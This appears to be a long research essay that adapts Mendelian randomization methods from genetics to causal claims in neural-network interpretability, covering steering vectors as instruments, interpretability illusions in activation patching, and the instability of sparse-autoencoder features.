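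Γ₁ = (a₁ + ρa₂) / (1 − τρ),  Γ₂ = (a₂ + τa₁) / (1 − τρ)

A variant that acts directly only on trait 1 has Γ₂/Γ₁ = τ, and one that acts directly only on trait 2 has Γ₂/Γ₁ = 1/ρ. If large direct effects are rare, few variants will have large direct effects on both traits. A plot of Γ₂ against Γ₁ will then have two arms, with slopes τ and 1/ρ, from which we can estimate the two causal effects.

Mo and Zhao find the arms with independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, which they adapted to handle noise and LD. The method fails if the direct effects on both traits follow bell curves, because the points then form an ellipse with no arms. It also doesn't identify which arm belongs to which trait, so Mo and Zhao settle this by assuming that |τρ| is less than 1, meaning the feedback between the traits dies out.

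The method replaces the exclusion restriction with the assumption that a variant's direct effects on the two traits are independent. In one simulation with 5,000 variants, trait 1 affected trait 2 but not vice versa. The table shows each method's estimate of trait 2's effect on trait 1, which should be zero.

| Method | Average estimate | 95% intervals that contained zero | Average width of interval |
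|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and Zhao | −0.002 | 93% | 0.16 |
| IVW | 0.43 | 0% | 0.21 |
| Weighted median | 0.06 | 22% | 0.08 |
| MR-Egger | −0.003 | 95% | 0.53 |

MR-Egger did well here apart from its wide intervals, but it was less reliable in simulations where the traits affected each other. There, its intervals contained the true effect 34% to 96% of the time, compared with 91% to 96% for the new method.

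On real data, Mo and Zhao's method led to some different conclusions from the older methods. IVW and the weighted median indicated that triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, raise the risk of type 2 diabetes. Mo and Zhao's method showed no clear effect (0.074, with a standard error of 0.133), though the standard error is large enough that a moderate effect remains possible. It did show that diabetes raises triglycerides. An earlier MR study had also found no evidence that triglycerides cause diabetes.

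The method needs no valid instruments, but its assumption is not weaker than InSIDE in every way. It rules out the uniform pattern, which MR-Egger handles well. In that pattern, the allele that raises the suspected cause always has a positive direct effect on the outcome, so the direct effects on the cause and the outcome are not independent. A shared factor can also bias the estimate. When Mo and Zhao added a shared factor to five simulated data sets, the average estimate was −0.32, compared with a true effect of −0.40.

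### How the methods compare

The next table shows the results for the five-instrument example, where the true effect is 0.5. The mode in the uniform pattern is approximate because it depends on the width of the curve.

| Method | What it assumes instead of the exclusion restriction | Uniform | Outlier | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVW | Direct effects cancel out | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| MR-Egger | Direct effects are unrelated to strength | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
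| Simple median | More than half of the instruments are valid | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Weighted median | More than half of the weight is valid | 0.62 | 0.50–0.66 | 0.80 |
| Mode | The largest group that agrees is valid | about 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| MR-PRESSO | Most instruments are valid and the rest stand out | about 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Each method is robust only to a particular pattern of side effects. MR-Egger is the best of the six in the uniform pattern and the worst in the outlier pattern. In the proportional pattern, all six give the same wrong answer.

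The 2016 simulations by Bowden and colleagues show the same thing with more realistic data. They used 20,000 people and 25 instruments, each with a 30% chance of being invalid. There was no causal effect, so the table shows how often each method gave a false positive. The penalised weighted median gives less weight to instruments whose ratios differ sharply from the IVW estimate.

| Direct effects | IVW | Weighted median | Penalised weighted median | MR-Egger |
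|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative, InSIDE holds | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| All positive, InSIDE holds | 70% | 25% | 36% | 6% |
| All through one confounder, InSIDE fails | 94% | 84% | 68% | 87% |

In the last row, MR-Egger's average estimate was 0.70, compared with 0.43 for IVW. The 2015 simulations had suggested that MR-Egger would be less biased than IVW when InSIDE failed, but in those simulations every variant had a direct effect as well as one through the confounder. The medians did better when fewer instruments were invalid. When each instrument had a 10% chance of being invalid instead of 30%, the penalised median found a false effect 13% of the time, while MR-Egger still found one 58% of the time.

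The methods can be tested on real data for HDL ("good") cholesterol. People with more of it have less heart disease, but trials of drugs that raise it have found no benefit, so an accurate method should find little or no effect. In the 2016 paper, IVW gave −0.25 and the simple median −0.27 (in log-odds of disease per standard deviation), which wrongly suggest protection. The weighted median gave −0.07 and MR-Egger −0.01, and neither differed significantly from zero. For LDL cholesterol, which trials have shown to be harmful, every method found a clear effect.

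MR-Egger may have reached the right answer for HDL partly by chance. Many of the variants also affect LDL cholesterol and triglycerides, roughly in proportion to their effect on HDL, so the InSIDE assumption is doubtful. MR-Egger also tends to find no effect whether or not there is one, as it did for blood pressure.

### When methods agree on the wrong answer

Researchers often run several of these methods for reassurance, but agreement between them is reassuring only if they would fail in different ways. Burgess and colleagues describe a study of LDL cholesterol and Alzheimer's disease that used 380 variants. IVW suggested that lowering LDL by one unit multiplies the odds of the disease by 0.83, and MR-Egger gave 0.64. Both results were highly significant and seemed to support lowering cholesterol to prevent Alzheimer's.

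The weighted median gave 0.97, close to no effect. The evidence for an effect came from variants in and around APOE, a gene that affects cholesterol and is a known risk factor for Alzheimer's. Without those variants, IVW and MR-Egger both gave 0.98. A few strong instruments with large direct effects had biased both estimates, much as in the outlier pattern. The weighted median revealed the problem because most of its weight came from other variants.

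In the proportional pattern, no choice of method would have helped, so researchers need more information about the side routes. If they can measure the shared factor, they can include it in the model. This is called multivariable MR:

Γⱼ = τ₁γ₁ⱼ + τ₂γ₂ⱼ + error

Here γ₁ⱼ and γ₂ⱼ are the variant's effects on the suspected cause and on the other factor, and τ₁ is the effect of the suspected cause with the other factor held fixed. The ratio of γ₁ⱼ to γ₂ⱼ must vary across instruments. If every variant raised body weight by the same amount per unit increase in blood pressure, the regression could not separate the effects of blood pressure and body weight.

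Researchers can also look for people in whom the instrument can't change the suspected cause. For example, some variants affect how the body processes alcohol, and researchers use them to study whether drinking causes disease. In East Asian societies, many women drink little or no alcohol for cultural reasons. If alcohol causes a disease, these variants should be associated with it in men but not in women. An association of the same size in both would suggest that the variants affect the disease through something other than drinking.

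This test would measure only the direct effects of the five instruments. In the proportional pattern, it would give 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, whereas valid instruments would all give zero. The test assumes that the direct effects are the same in both groups and that the groups don't differ in other ways that matter. People who choose not to drink may differ from drinkers in their health, for example. In a neural network, a researcher could avoid that problem by holding the suspected cause fixed and checking whether the instruments still change the output.

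## Using several interventions on a network as instruments

Geneticists use Mendelian randomization because they can't set a person's cholesterol and see what happens. Interpretability researchers can set any activation to any value, so they don't need instruments for some questions about a network's components. For example, they can test directly whether an attention head affects refusal by ablating the head.

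Other questions are about concepts, such as whether a language model that is more confident in an answer is less likely to abandon it when a user objects. Researchers can't set confidence directly. They can change the model's activations by adding a steering vector meant to raise confidence, but the vector may also make the model more formal. If formality also makes the model stick to its answers, the vector affects the behaviour by a route that bypasses confidence, which violates the exclusion restriction just as horizontal pleiotropy does.

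The other two conditions for an instrument are easier to meet here than in genetics. The researcher decides when to apply the vector, so no confounder can influence it, and can check that the vector is relevant by measuring whether it changes confidence.

Interpretability papers rarely state assumptions like the exclusion restriction. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) list several for activation patching, including "pathway exclusivity", the assumption that the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions. A second audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were unlikely to find one. Lin and Liu ask researchers to disclose their assumptions but do not propose using instruments.

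### The design

Limited searches of preprints found no published test of several interventions as instruments, so the following is a proposal:

1. Choose a measure of the concept that is separate from the behaviour. For confidence, it could be the log-odds of being right that the model states when asked how sure it is.
2. Build interventions aimed at confidence in different ways, such as steering vectors from several kinds of prompt, learned features, and patches from questions the model finds easy.
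3. On one set of prompts, apply each intervention *j* and record the average change in confidence, γⱼ.
4. On a second set, in which a user objects to a correct answer, record the average change in the log-odds that the model keeps its answer, Γⱼ.
5. Repeat both measurements with random vectors of the same size, to estimate general disruption.
6. Calculate the ratios Γⱼ/γⱼ, check with Cochran's Q whether they agree, and compare the IVW, MR-Egger and median estimates.

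Estimating γⱼ and Γⱼ on separate sets of prompts keeps their chance errors independent. A researcher who tries many interventions and keeps the strongest should choose them on a third set, because their estimated strengths will otherwise be exaggerated.

If an intervention raises confidence by 2 and the log-odds of keeping the answer by 1, its ratio is 0.5. Ten very different interventions with ratios near 0.5 would be fairly good evidence that raising confidence by 1 raises those log-odds by about 0.5, though the strength of this evidence depends on several assumptions.

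### Is the concept the same thing every time?

In the slides *Using Mendelian randomization to discover biological mechanisms*, Zhao (2023) calls gene-environment equivalence the fundamental biological assumption of MR. Under this assumption, a given change in cholesterol has the same effect whether a gene or something else, such as diet, caused it.

Zhao also shows that valid instruments can have different ratios. Suppose the measured cause is a sum of two parts, X = X₁ + X₂, whose effects on the outcome are β₁ and β₂. Instruments that change only X₁ have a ratio of β₁, and those that change only X₂ have a ratio of β₂.

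Stated confidence could easily be a sum like this. One part might be how strongly the model favours its answer, with an effect of 0.8, and the other an assertive style, with an effect of 0.1. Q would then show that the interventions give different estimates, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the differences to side effects. The IVW estimate would fall between 0.1 and 0.8, depending on which interventions the researcher tried.

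One response is to look for clusters of instruments with similar ratios. Zhao describes a method for this, MR-PATH, which found two clusters among variants that affect body mass index when the outcome was type 2 diabetes. Some of the variants may also affect diabetes through insulin, so a cluster can reflect a shared side effect instead of a separate part of the cause, and researchers can't tell which from the ratios. In a network, the researcher can at least read the outputs produced under each cluster of interventions and see what else changed.

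### Near copies

Using ten instruments is better than using one only if they could fail in different ways. The clearest way to violate this condition is to use one steering vector at several strengths. If the response is linear, doubling the strength doubles the change in confidence, as well as both the intended effect and the side effect. The ratios then agree perfectly however large the side effect is, as in the proportional pattern from the five-instrument example.

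Rebuilding the vector from new examples hardly helps. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat by taking the average difference between the model's activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. Vectors for the same behaviour built from different samples of 200 to 500 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

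Changing the type of prompt made much more difference. Braun and colleagues tried seven types, which varied in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the final answer. The cosine similarity between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors still worked about equally well on average, and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

Interventions with low similarity can still share side effects. If every prompt that encourages confidence also encourages formality, every vector built from those prompts may contain both. Suppose the true effect is 0.5, three such vectors each have a ratio of 0.8, and a patch and a learned feature each have a ratio of 0.5. The median of the five is 0.8, but it falls to 0.5 if the three vectors count as one instrument. Before seeing the results, researchers should therefore group the interventions by how they built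 them. They should then check that leaving out any one group doesn't change the conclusion.

### Can InSIDE hold under superposition?

MR-Egger relies on the InSIDE assumption, that direct effects are unrelated to strength. Let *c* be the direction that represents confidence and *f* the direction of another feature, both of length 1. If the response is linear, adding a vector *d* to the activations gives

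γ = c·d,  α = β(f·d)

where β is the other feature's effect on the behaviour. If the vectors are random and vary equally in all directions, the MR-Egger slope is on average

τ + β(c·f)

so InSIDE fails whenever the two directions overlap. The bias may be small. With β = 0.5 and an overlap of 0.1, it is 0.05.

Random vectors barely change confidence, though, so a researcher would use vectors built to change it. Suppose each vector is a multiple of *c* + 0.6*f*, because confidence and formality went together in the prompts. The bias is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, even if *c* and *f* are exactly at right angles. The way researchers build the vectors can therefore cause much more bias than superposition does.

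Superposition also spreads small side effects over many features. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) proved an upper bound on how far the result of changing one feature can differ from an ideal, isolated change. The part of the bound that comes from the intervention is proportional to

δ² Σ (fₖ·fⱼ)²

where δ is the size of the change to feature *j* and the sum covers all the other features. Their main experiment used 65,536 learned features in a model with 2,304-dimensional activations. With so many features, this sum must average at least 65,536/2,304 − 1, or about 27. The typical overlap can be as low as 0.02, but there are 65,535 of them.

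If the small side effects push the behaviour in random directions, they will mostly cancel out, though they would add noise to the ratios, and InSIDE would roughly hold. InSIDE would fail if features that overlap more with confidence also tended to push the behaviour in the same direction.

Miller and colleagues also tried to reduce the overlaps by penalising overlapping features in a sparse autoencoder, then fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B with the autoencoder in place. To test the result, they found 12 features that seemed to represent male first names and swapped one for another while the model solved maths problems about people with those names. Across 3,960 combinations of names and problems, the new name appeared in 62.2% of solutions without the penalty and 74.9% with the strictest penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

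This is stronger evidence for a more reliable swap than for fewer side effects. The share of the original wording that survived the swap rose only from 0.763 to 0.773, and it fell under the two milder penalties. Accuracy is also an easy test, since a character's name doesn't affect the sum. And because the method retrains the model, it doesn't make interventions on the original model any more isolated.

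### Which sign counts as positive?

The MR-Egger estimate depends on which allele the researcher counts. A steering vector *v* poses the same problem, because −*v* is an equally good label for the same direction. Researchers could by convention use the sign that raises the measured concept, but that sign may be hard to determine. In the study by Braun and colleagues, steering moved the model away from the intended behaviour on about a third of test prompts. The proportion ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and near 50% the choice of sign is almost arbitrary.

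A researcher can avoid much of the problem by applying both *v* and −*v* to the same prompts. If the resulting changes in behaviour are Γ₊ and Γ₋, they split into two parts:

signed part = (Γ₊ − Γ₋) / 2,  common part = (Γ₊ + Γ₋) / 2

For example, if *v* raises the log-odds of keeping an answer by 0.9 and −*v* raises them by 0.1, the signed part is 0.4 and the common part, which is the same in both directions, is 0.5. The common part may be general disruption, as when several of Yap's steering vectors stopped the model from asking questions. Using only the signed part of both γ and Γ removes the common part.

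This leaves little for MR-Egger to correct. MR-Egger best handles a side effect that is the same size for every vector, whatever its strength, and in a network such an effect will often be disruption. Neither method removes a side effect that reverses with the vector and grows in proportion to its strength. For example, if *v* makes the model more formal and −*v* makes it less formal, the change in formality stays in the signed part.

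### Uneven and curved responses

When steering has the opposite of its intended effect on some prompts, the estimated average effect can be misleading even without side effects. Suppose an intervention raises confidence by 1 on two-thirds of prompts, where each unit of confidence increases the behaviour by 0.5. On the remaining third, it lowers confidence by 1, and each unit of confidence increases the behaviour by 0.8. The average change is 0.33 in confidence and 0.07 in behaviour, so the estimated effect is their ratio, 0.2, which is lower than the effect in either group.

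Zhao notes that without a linear model, MR requires monotonicity, meaning an instrument never pushes the cause in opposite directions in different people. Braun and colleagues' results suggest that steering vectors often violate this condition. Researchers could restrict the analysis to kinds of prompt on which an intervention reliably raises confidence, provided they use separate data to choose those kinds.

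Braun (2025) discusses the same experiments at greater length in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and attributes the unreliability to steering in a straight direction when the model may represent the behaviour non-linearly. The evidence is indirect. Steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example were well separated along the steering vector.

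A curved response can also look like a side effect. Suppose the effect of confidence levels off, so that three valid interventions raise confidence by 1, 2 and 3 but raise the log-odds of keeping the answer by 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The ratios of the second effect to the first are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. MR-Egger gives a slope of 0.20 and an intercept of 0.33, which would suggest directional pleiotropy where there is none. The researcher can check for curvature by applying each intervention at several strengths, and then use only the range where the response is nearly linear.

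Components can also interact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) argues that interactions are probably widespread in activation patching, and that the only methods guaranteed to control for them are too slow for today's large models. The effect of confidence may therefore depend on what else the network is doing, so an estimate from one set of prompts may not apply to another.

### Does the probe measure the concept?

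If the researcher measures confidence with a linear probe, steering along the probe's direction will raise the reading by construction, whether or not the model becomes more confident. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) cite several studies which found that the directions that best read a concept differ from those that change it. A probe on a later layer is a safer measure, and the model's answers to other questions are safer still.

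If an intervention raises the reading more than it raises confidence itself, γⱼ is too large and the ratio is too small. Q can detect this if the error varies between interventions. If the reading is always twice what it should be, the ratios agree and the estimate is half the true effect. Using two unrelated measures of confidence would help catch this constant error.

Muratore and Mathis also describe a useful check for side effects. An intervention on a city's continent should change the model's answer to a question about the city's continent but not to one about its language. To check an intervention on confidence, a researcher could ask the model to copy out a sentence. The model's confidence in an earlier answer should not affect the copying, so an intervention that changes it probably has side effects.

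### Patches that work by another route

A patch can change the output as if it had changed the concept, but do so through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, called this an interpretability illusion. They studied patches that replace an activation's value along one direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

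The paper's simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output. It stores three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes the output as twice the second plus the third. The first is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, because it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries *x* to the output.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, changes the stored numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. It would also be 5 if the patch had replaced the signal, but the third number is still 1. The output changed because the patch added part of the difference in the disconnected number to the dormant one.

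Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the names task described earlier, in which the model completes a sentence with the name that occurs only once. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average. The residual stream is the running total that all the layers read from and add to.

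| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | −8% | 123.6% |
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward block, the direction had a large effect although the whole block had almost none, and removing its disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference. Makelov and colleagues concluded that only the residual stream direction was faithful to how the model works.

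In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" and treated such effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also noted that the patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, and took this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it seldom changes the answer.

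Wu and colleagues also argued that the test with the disconnected part rejects good directions. In the three-number network, they applied it to the third number, which carries the signal, and the output fell from 5 to 1.8. The output fell only because they didn't rescale the direction after removing part of it. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, brings the output back to 5. The rescaled test also passes the illusory direction, because the network's output depends on only one direction, so this network can't show whether the test works.

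For the instrument design, the pathway through which a patch affects the output matters more than the label. If the concept doesn't normally use that pathway, the patch's ratio doesn't measure the concept's normal effect.

### Interventions trained to have large effects

The GPT-2 results contain another puzzle, which is that both DAS directions had larger effects than patching everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show how part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. Suppose switching inputs changes the activations by Δ, and *w* is how steeply the output changes with each activation. To a first approximation, patching along a direction *d* of length 1 has the effect

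(d·w)(d·Δ)

and the effects of directions at right angles add up to the effect of patching everything, w·Δ. One part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back.

For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1), patching everything has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and *w* has an effect of 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. If *w* is (0, 1) instead, patching everything has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which has the same form as the illusion.

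Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on 90 tasks and 14 models. Its usual training objective pushes the probability of the target answer as high as possible. With this objective, DAS interventions just before the output had a larger effect than switching the whole input in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, typically 1.6 to 3 times as large. When they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of switching the input, the result was typically within 3% of that effect, which indicates that the excess came mostly from the objective.

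In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of those changes were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of switching the input. Holding attention patterns fixed removed 58% of DAS's total excess over whole-activation patching, so much of that excess came from changes in attention.

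This does not settle the dispute over the illusion. In the three-number network, the illusory patch has exactly the same effect as patching everything, so the size of the effect can't show that the patch is illusory. Conversely, patching the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful has a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream. Comparing a learned direction with the whole activation shows how much of the direction's effect the network itself produces at that location, but not whether the direction represents the concept.

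A direction trained to change the behaviour is a poor instrument, because training rewards direct effects as much as effects through the concept. Training it to change the concept measure could likewise inflate γⱼ, making the ratio too small. Differences of means are safer, and Braun and colleagues used them to build their steering vectors. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments inside the smaller models, differences of means had roughly the same effect as patching the whole activation. Those experiments replaced activations rather than adding to them, so the numbers may not apply to steering.

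### When the design would reveal a side effect

The design is most likely to reveal a side effect that only some of the interventions have. If one of eight unrelated interventions is a learned feature that also makes the model more formal, its ratio will stand out and the median will hardly change. But the design would miss a side effect that all the interventions share in proportion to their strength. This is a serious risk in a network, because researchers tend to build interventions from similar prompts, and anything that correlates with confidence in those prompts can end up in every intervention.

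Unlike a geneticist, an interpretability researcher can hold the suspected cause fixed. One way is to add the steering vector at layer 10, then at layer 20 reset the reading along the confidence direction to its unsteered value, and see whether the behaviour still changes. The reset should cover every token position, since confidence could otherwise still affect the output through the positions that were not reset. If the true effect of confidence is 0.5 and a shared side effect has raised every ratio to 0.8, the behaviour should still change by about 0.3 for each unit of confidence that the steering added before the reset.

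This test would catch the patch in the three-number network. The third number was already 1, so resetting it to 1 leaves the output at 5.

The test depends on finding the right direction for confidence. If the model also represents confidence elsewhere, some of the real effect of confidence will remain after the reset and look like a side effect. If the direction also represents formality, the reset will remove the side effect along with the real effect and make the intervention look valid. Random vectors would again help show how much the reset itself disrupts the model.

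If the reset works well, the researcher can measure each intervention's side effect and subtract it, so one good intervention may be enough. Using several interventions as instruments makes more sense when the researcher can measure a concept from the model's answers but can't find where the model represents it. In that case, I would put little weight on agreement among steering vectors alone, and much more on agreement among steering vectors, patches and learned features that came from different data.

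## Where genes and network components differ

Geneticists can assume that their studies all draw on the same list of variants, that inheritance shuffles those variants, and that the variants' effects mostly add up. These assumptions may not hold for a neural network. But researchers can experiment on a network far more freely than on a person, so they have less need for some genetic methods.

### Learned features have no fixed list

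A variant at a given position on chromosome 1 is the same variant in every study, so one team can check another team's result in new people. Neurons and attention heads also form a fixed list within one network, but the list of learned features depends on how researchers train the sparse autoencoder that produces them.

One choice is the size of the dictionary, the set of features the autoencoder learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features to the smallest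 dictionary cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so that dictionary had been missing information.

Larger dictionaries can also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one per colour and one per shape, with two active for each object. A large one might have nine, one per combination, such as "blue square", because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of two. Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "famous person", "German" and "word starting with a capital E".

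Even the random seed affects which features a sparse autoencoder learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features per autoencoder, only 42% of features had a match in the other autoencoder. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% did. Across nine seeds in the smaller model, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Leask and colleagues had found a 94% match between autoencoders of the same size, but they used an older type, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more consistent across seeds.

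This instability weakens fine-mapping most, because PIPs and credible sets cover only the candidates included in the analysis. Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for explosives, while a larger one has separate features for explosives in mining, in fiction and in requests for instructions. SuSiE might identify one cause of refusal with the first dictionary and three with the second, although the network is the same. Colocalization has a similar problem because the prior odds of a shared cause depend on the number of candidates.

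The problem is less serious if the features that appear in only some training runs have little influence. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never, and the unstable ones often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

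Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features in different runs span much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differ. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested how far this agreement extends to the effects of features on each other. An attribution graph here is a table of how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. Li trained autoencoders on two adjacent layers of Pythia-70M with six seeds, then tried to rebuild one seed's graph from another's. Li scored the reconstructions on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than a table of zeros.

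| Method | What it tries to rebuild | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Match features one to one | Whole graph | 0.22 |
| Combine several features | Whole graph | 0.57 |
| Combine several features, active or not | Part for the first seed's active features | 0.85 |
| Combine several features, active ones only | Part for the first seed's active features | 0.47 |

The drop from 0.85 to 0.47 comes largely from how these autoencoders select features. They keep the 32 features with the highest scores at each position and set the rest to zero, so a feature just above the cutoff in one run may correspond to features just below it in another. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff reversed 73% of the drop.

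Fine-mapping could therefore still work if researchers ran it on several dictionaries and compared the subspaces that the credible sets span, instead of matching features one by one. They can also make dictionaries from different seeds more alike by constraining the autoencoder's weights, as *Aligned Training* (2026) describes.

Another option is to use neurons as the units of analysis. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate a feed-forward block. In most of the configurations tested on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, more than half of the features that recurred across seeds corresponded to single neurons, so many of the most reproducible features were already in the network's fixed set of neurons.

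### One behaviour, several circuits

A fixed list of components would not guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer every time.

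*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that larger networks can also have several circuits with little overlap for the same task. Even 100 connections have about 10³⁰ subsets, so many that some very different ones will add up to nearly the same output. If the model's top answer scores well above the others, the small difference in output doesn't change the answer. The proof doesn't show how often researchers will come across such circuits.

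*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in real language models to find alternative circuits. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The mechanism can also vary within a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared circuits for different versions of the same task, and each circuit also worked on the other version in only 43 of 136 pairs. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of single neurons varied considerably from one example of a task to the next.

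These findings make circuit overlap an even weaker substitute for colocalization. If one behaviour can have two circuits with little in common, a small overlap between the circuits for refusal and flattery does not show that the two behaviours have separate causes.

However, much of this difficulty comes from asking whether a circuit can produce a behaviour with the rest of the network disabled. Geneticists instead ask whether changing a variant would change the trait with the rest of the genome in place, and interpretability researchers can ask the same about a component. Once they have chosen the prompts and the replacement value, ablating one neuron in the intact XOR network has one definite effect, even if many circuits could produce the behaviour.

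### What shuffles the candidates?

Inheritance sorts different chromosomes independently, and recombination separates variants on the same chromosome. If θ is the chance that two variants separate in one generation, and mating is random, their correlation after *t* generations is roughly

r_t = r₀(1 − θ)ᵗ

For variants on different chromosomes, θ is 0.5, so the correlation halves every generation and almost disappears after ten. For variants a million letters apart, θ is about 0.01, and 37% of the correlation remains after 100 generations but less than 1% after 500. For variants a thousand letters apart, θ is about 0.00001, and 99% remains after 1,000 generations. LD therefore mostly fades with distance, although differences in ancestry can create correlations between distant variants.

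Nothing similar happens inside one trained network. If two features activate together because texts tend to mention both concepts, collecting more texts of the same kind will not separate them.

Features can also affect each other, whereas one inherited variant doesn't cause another. Li examined five public pairs of autoencoders on adjacent layers and found that zeroing one active feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Suppose a researcher fine-maps refusal using features from layers 10 and 11 together, and a feature in layer 10 affects refusal only through one in layer 11. The regression will attribute the whole effect to the later feature. Researchers should therefore fine-map one layer at a time.

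The lack of shuffling would most damage Mendelian randomization based on natural variation in activations, because the prompt could confound the results. Training many networks from random seeds would not solve this, because a seed changes the whole network instead of shuffling its features one at a time.

Researchers can, however, randomize which features are active themselves. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active features on each prompt and randomly kept or removed each one independently. They tested 384 such combinations per prompt. With that many, the typical correlation between two features' on-off settings is only about 0.05, however strongly the features are naturally correlated.

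The experiment is better than inheritance in this respect, but removing several features at once may put the network in a state that no real prompt would produce.

### Networks are easier to experiment on

Geneticists can't rerun a person's life with one variant changed, but they can do something similar with cells. In a method called Perturb-seq, they give the cells in a dish short pieces of RNA, assigned at random, that each guide a protein to one gene. The protein reduces that gene's activity. The geneticists then sequence the RNA in each cell to learn which gene was suppressed and how active thousands of other genes were. They measure the effects of suppressing each gene by comparing those cells with cells whose guide has no target.

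Replogle and colleagues (2022) used this method to suppress every active gene in a line of leukaemia cells, as part of a project with more than 2.5 million cells. This produced a table with a row for each suppressed gene and a column for each gene whose activity they measured. A table of ablation results has the same form, with components as rows and behaviours as columns, so such screens resemble experiments on networks more closely than a GWAS does.

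Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ran a similar screen inside Geneformer, a transformer network trained on gene activity in single cells. Using 20 cells from Replogle and colleagues' data as inputs, Kendiukhov ablated each of 4,065 learned features in layer 5 and measured how features in three later layers changed. The screen took 17.7 hours and produced 1,393,850 connections.

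An earlier analysis covered only 30 features per layer, chosen because they matched known biology. In the full screen, 8 of the 20 most connected features had no biological label, so the earlier approach would have missed them. The number of connections is less reliable. A connection required Cohen's *d* above 0.5 and a minimum level of consistency across cells. With only 20 cells, chance alone would produce a *d* that large about 4% of the time if the changes were normally distributed around zero. With roughly 56 million pairs of features to test, chance could account for up to about 2 million connections before applying the consistency requirement.

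Easy access to a network's components removes much of the need for colocalization and some of the need for Mendelian randomization. Interpretability researchers could also adopt some habits from genetic screens. Geneticists usually target each gene with more than one guide, in case one has side effects, and they check that the gene's activity fell. The proposal to use several interventions on a network as instruments includes similar precautions.

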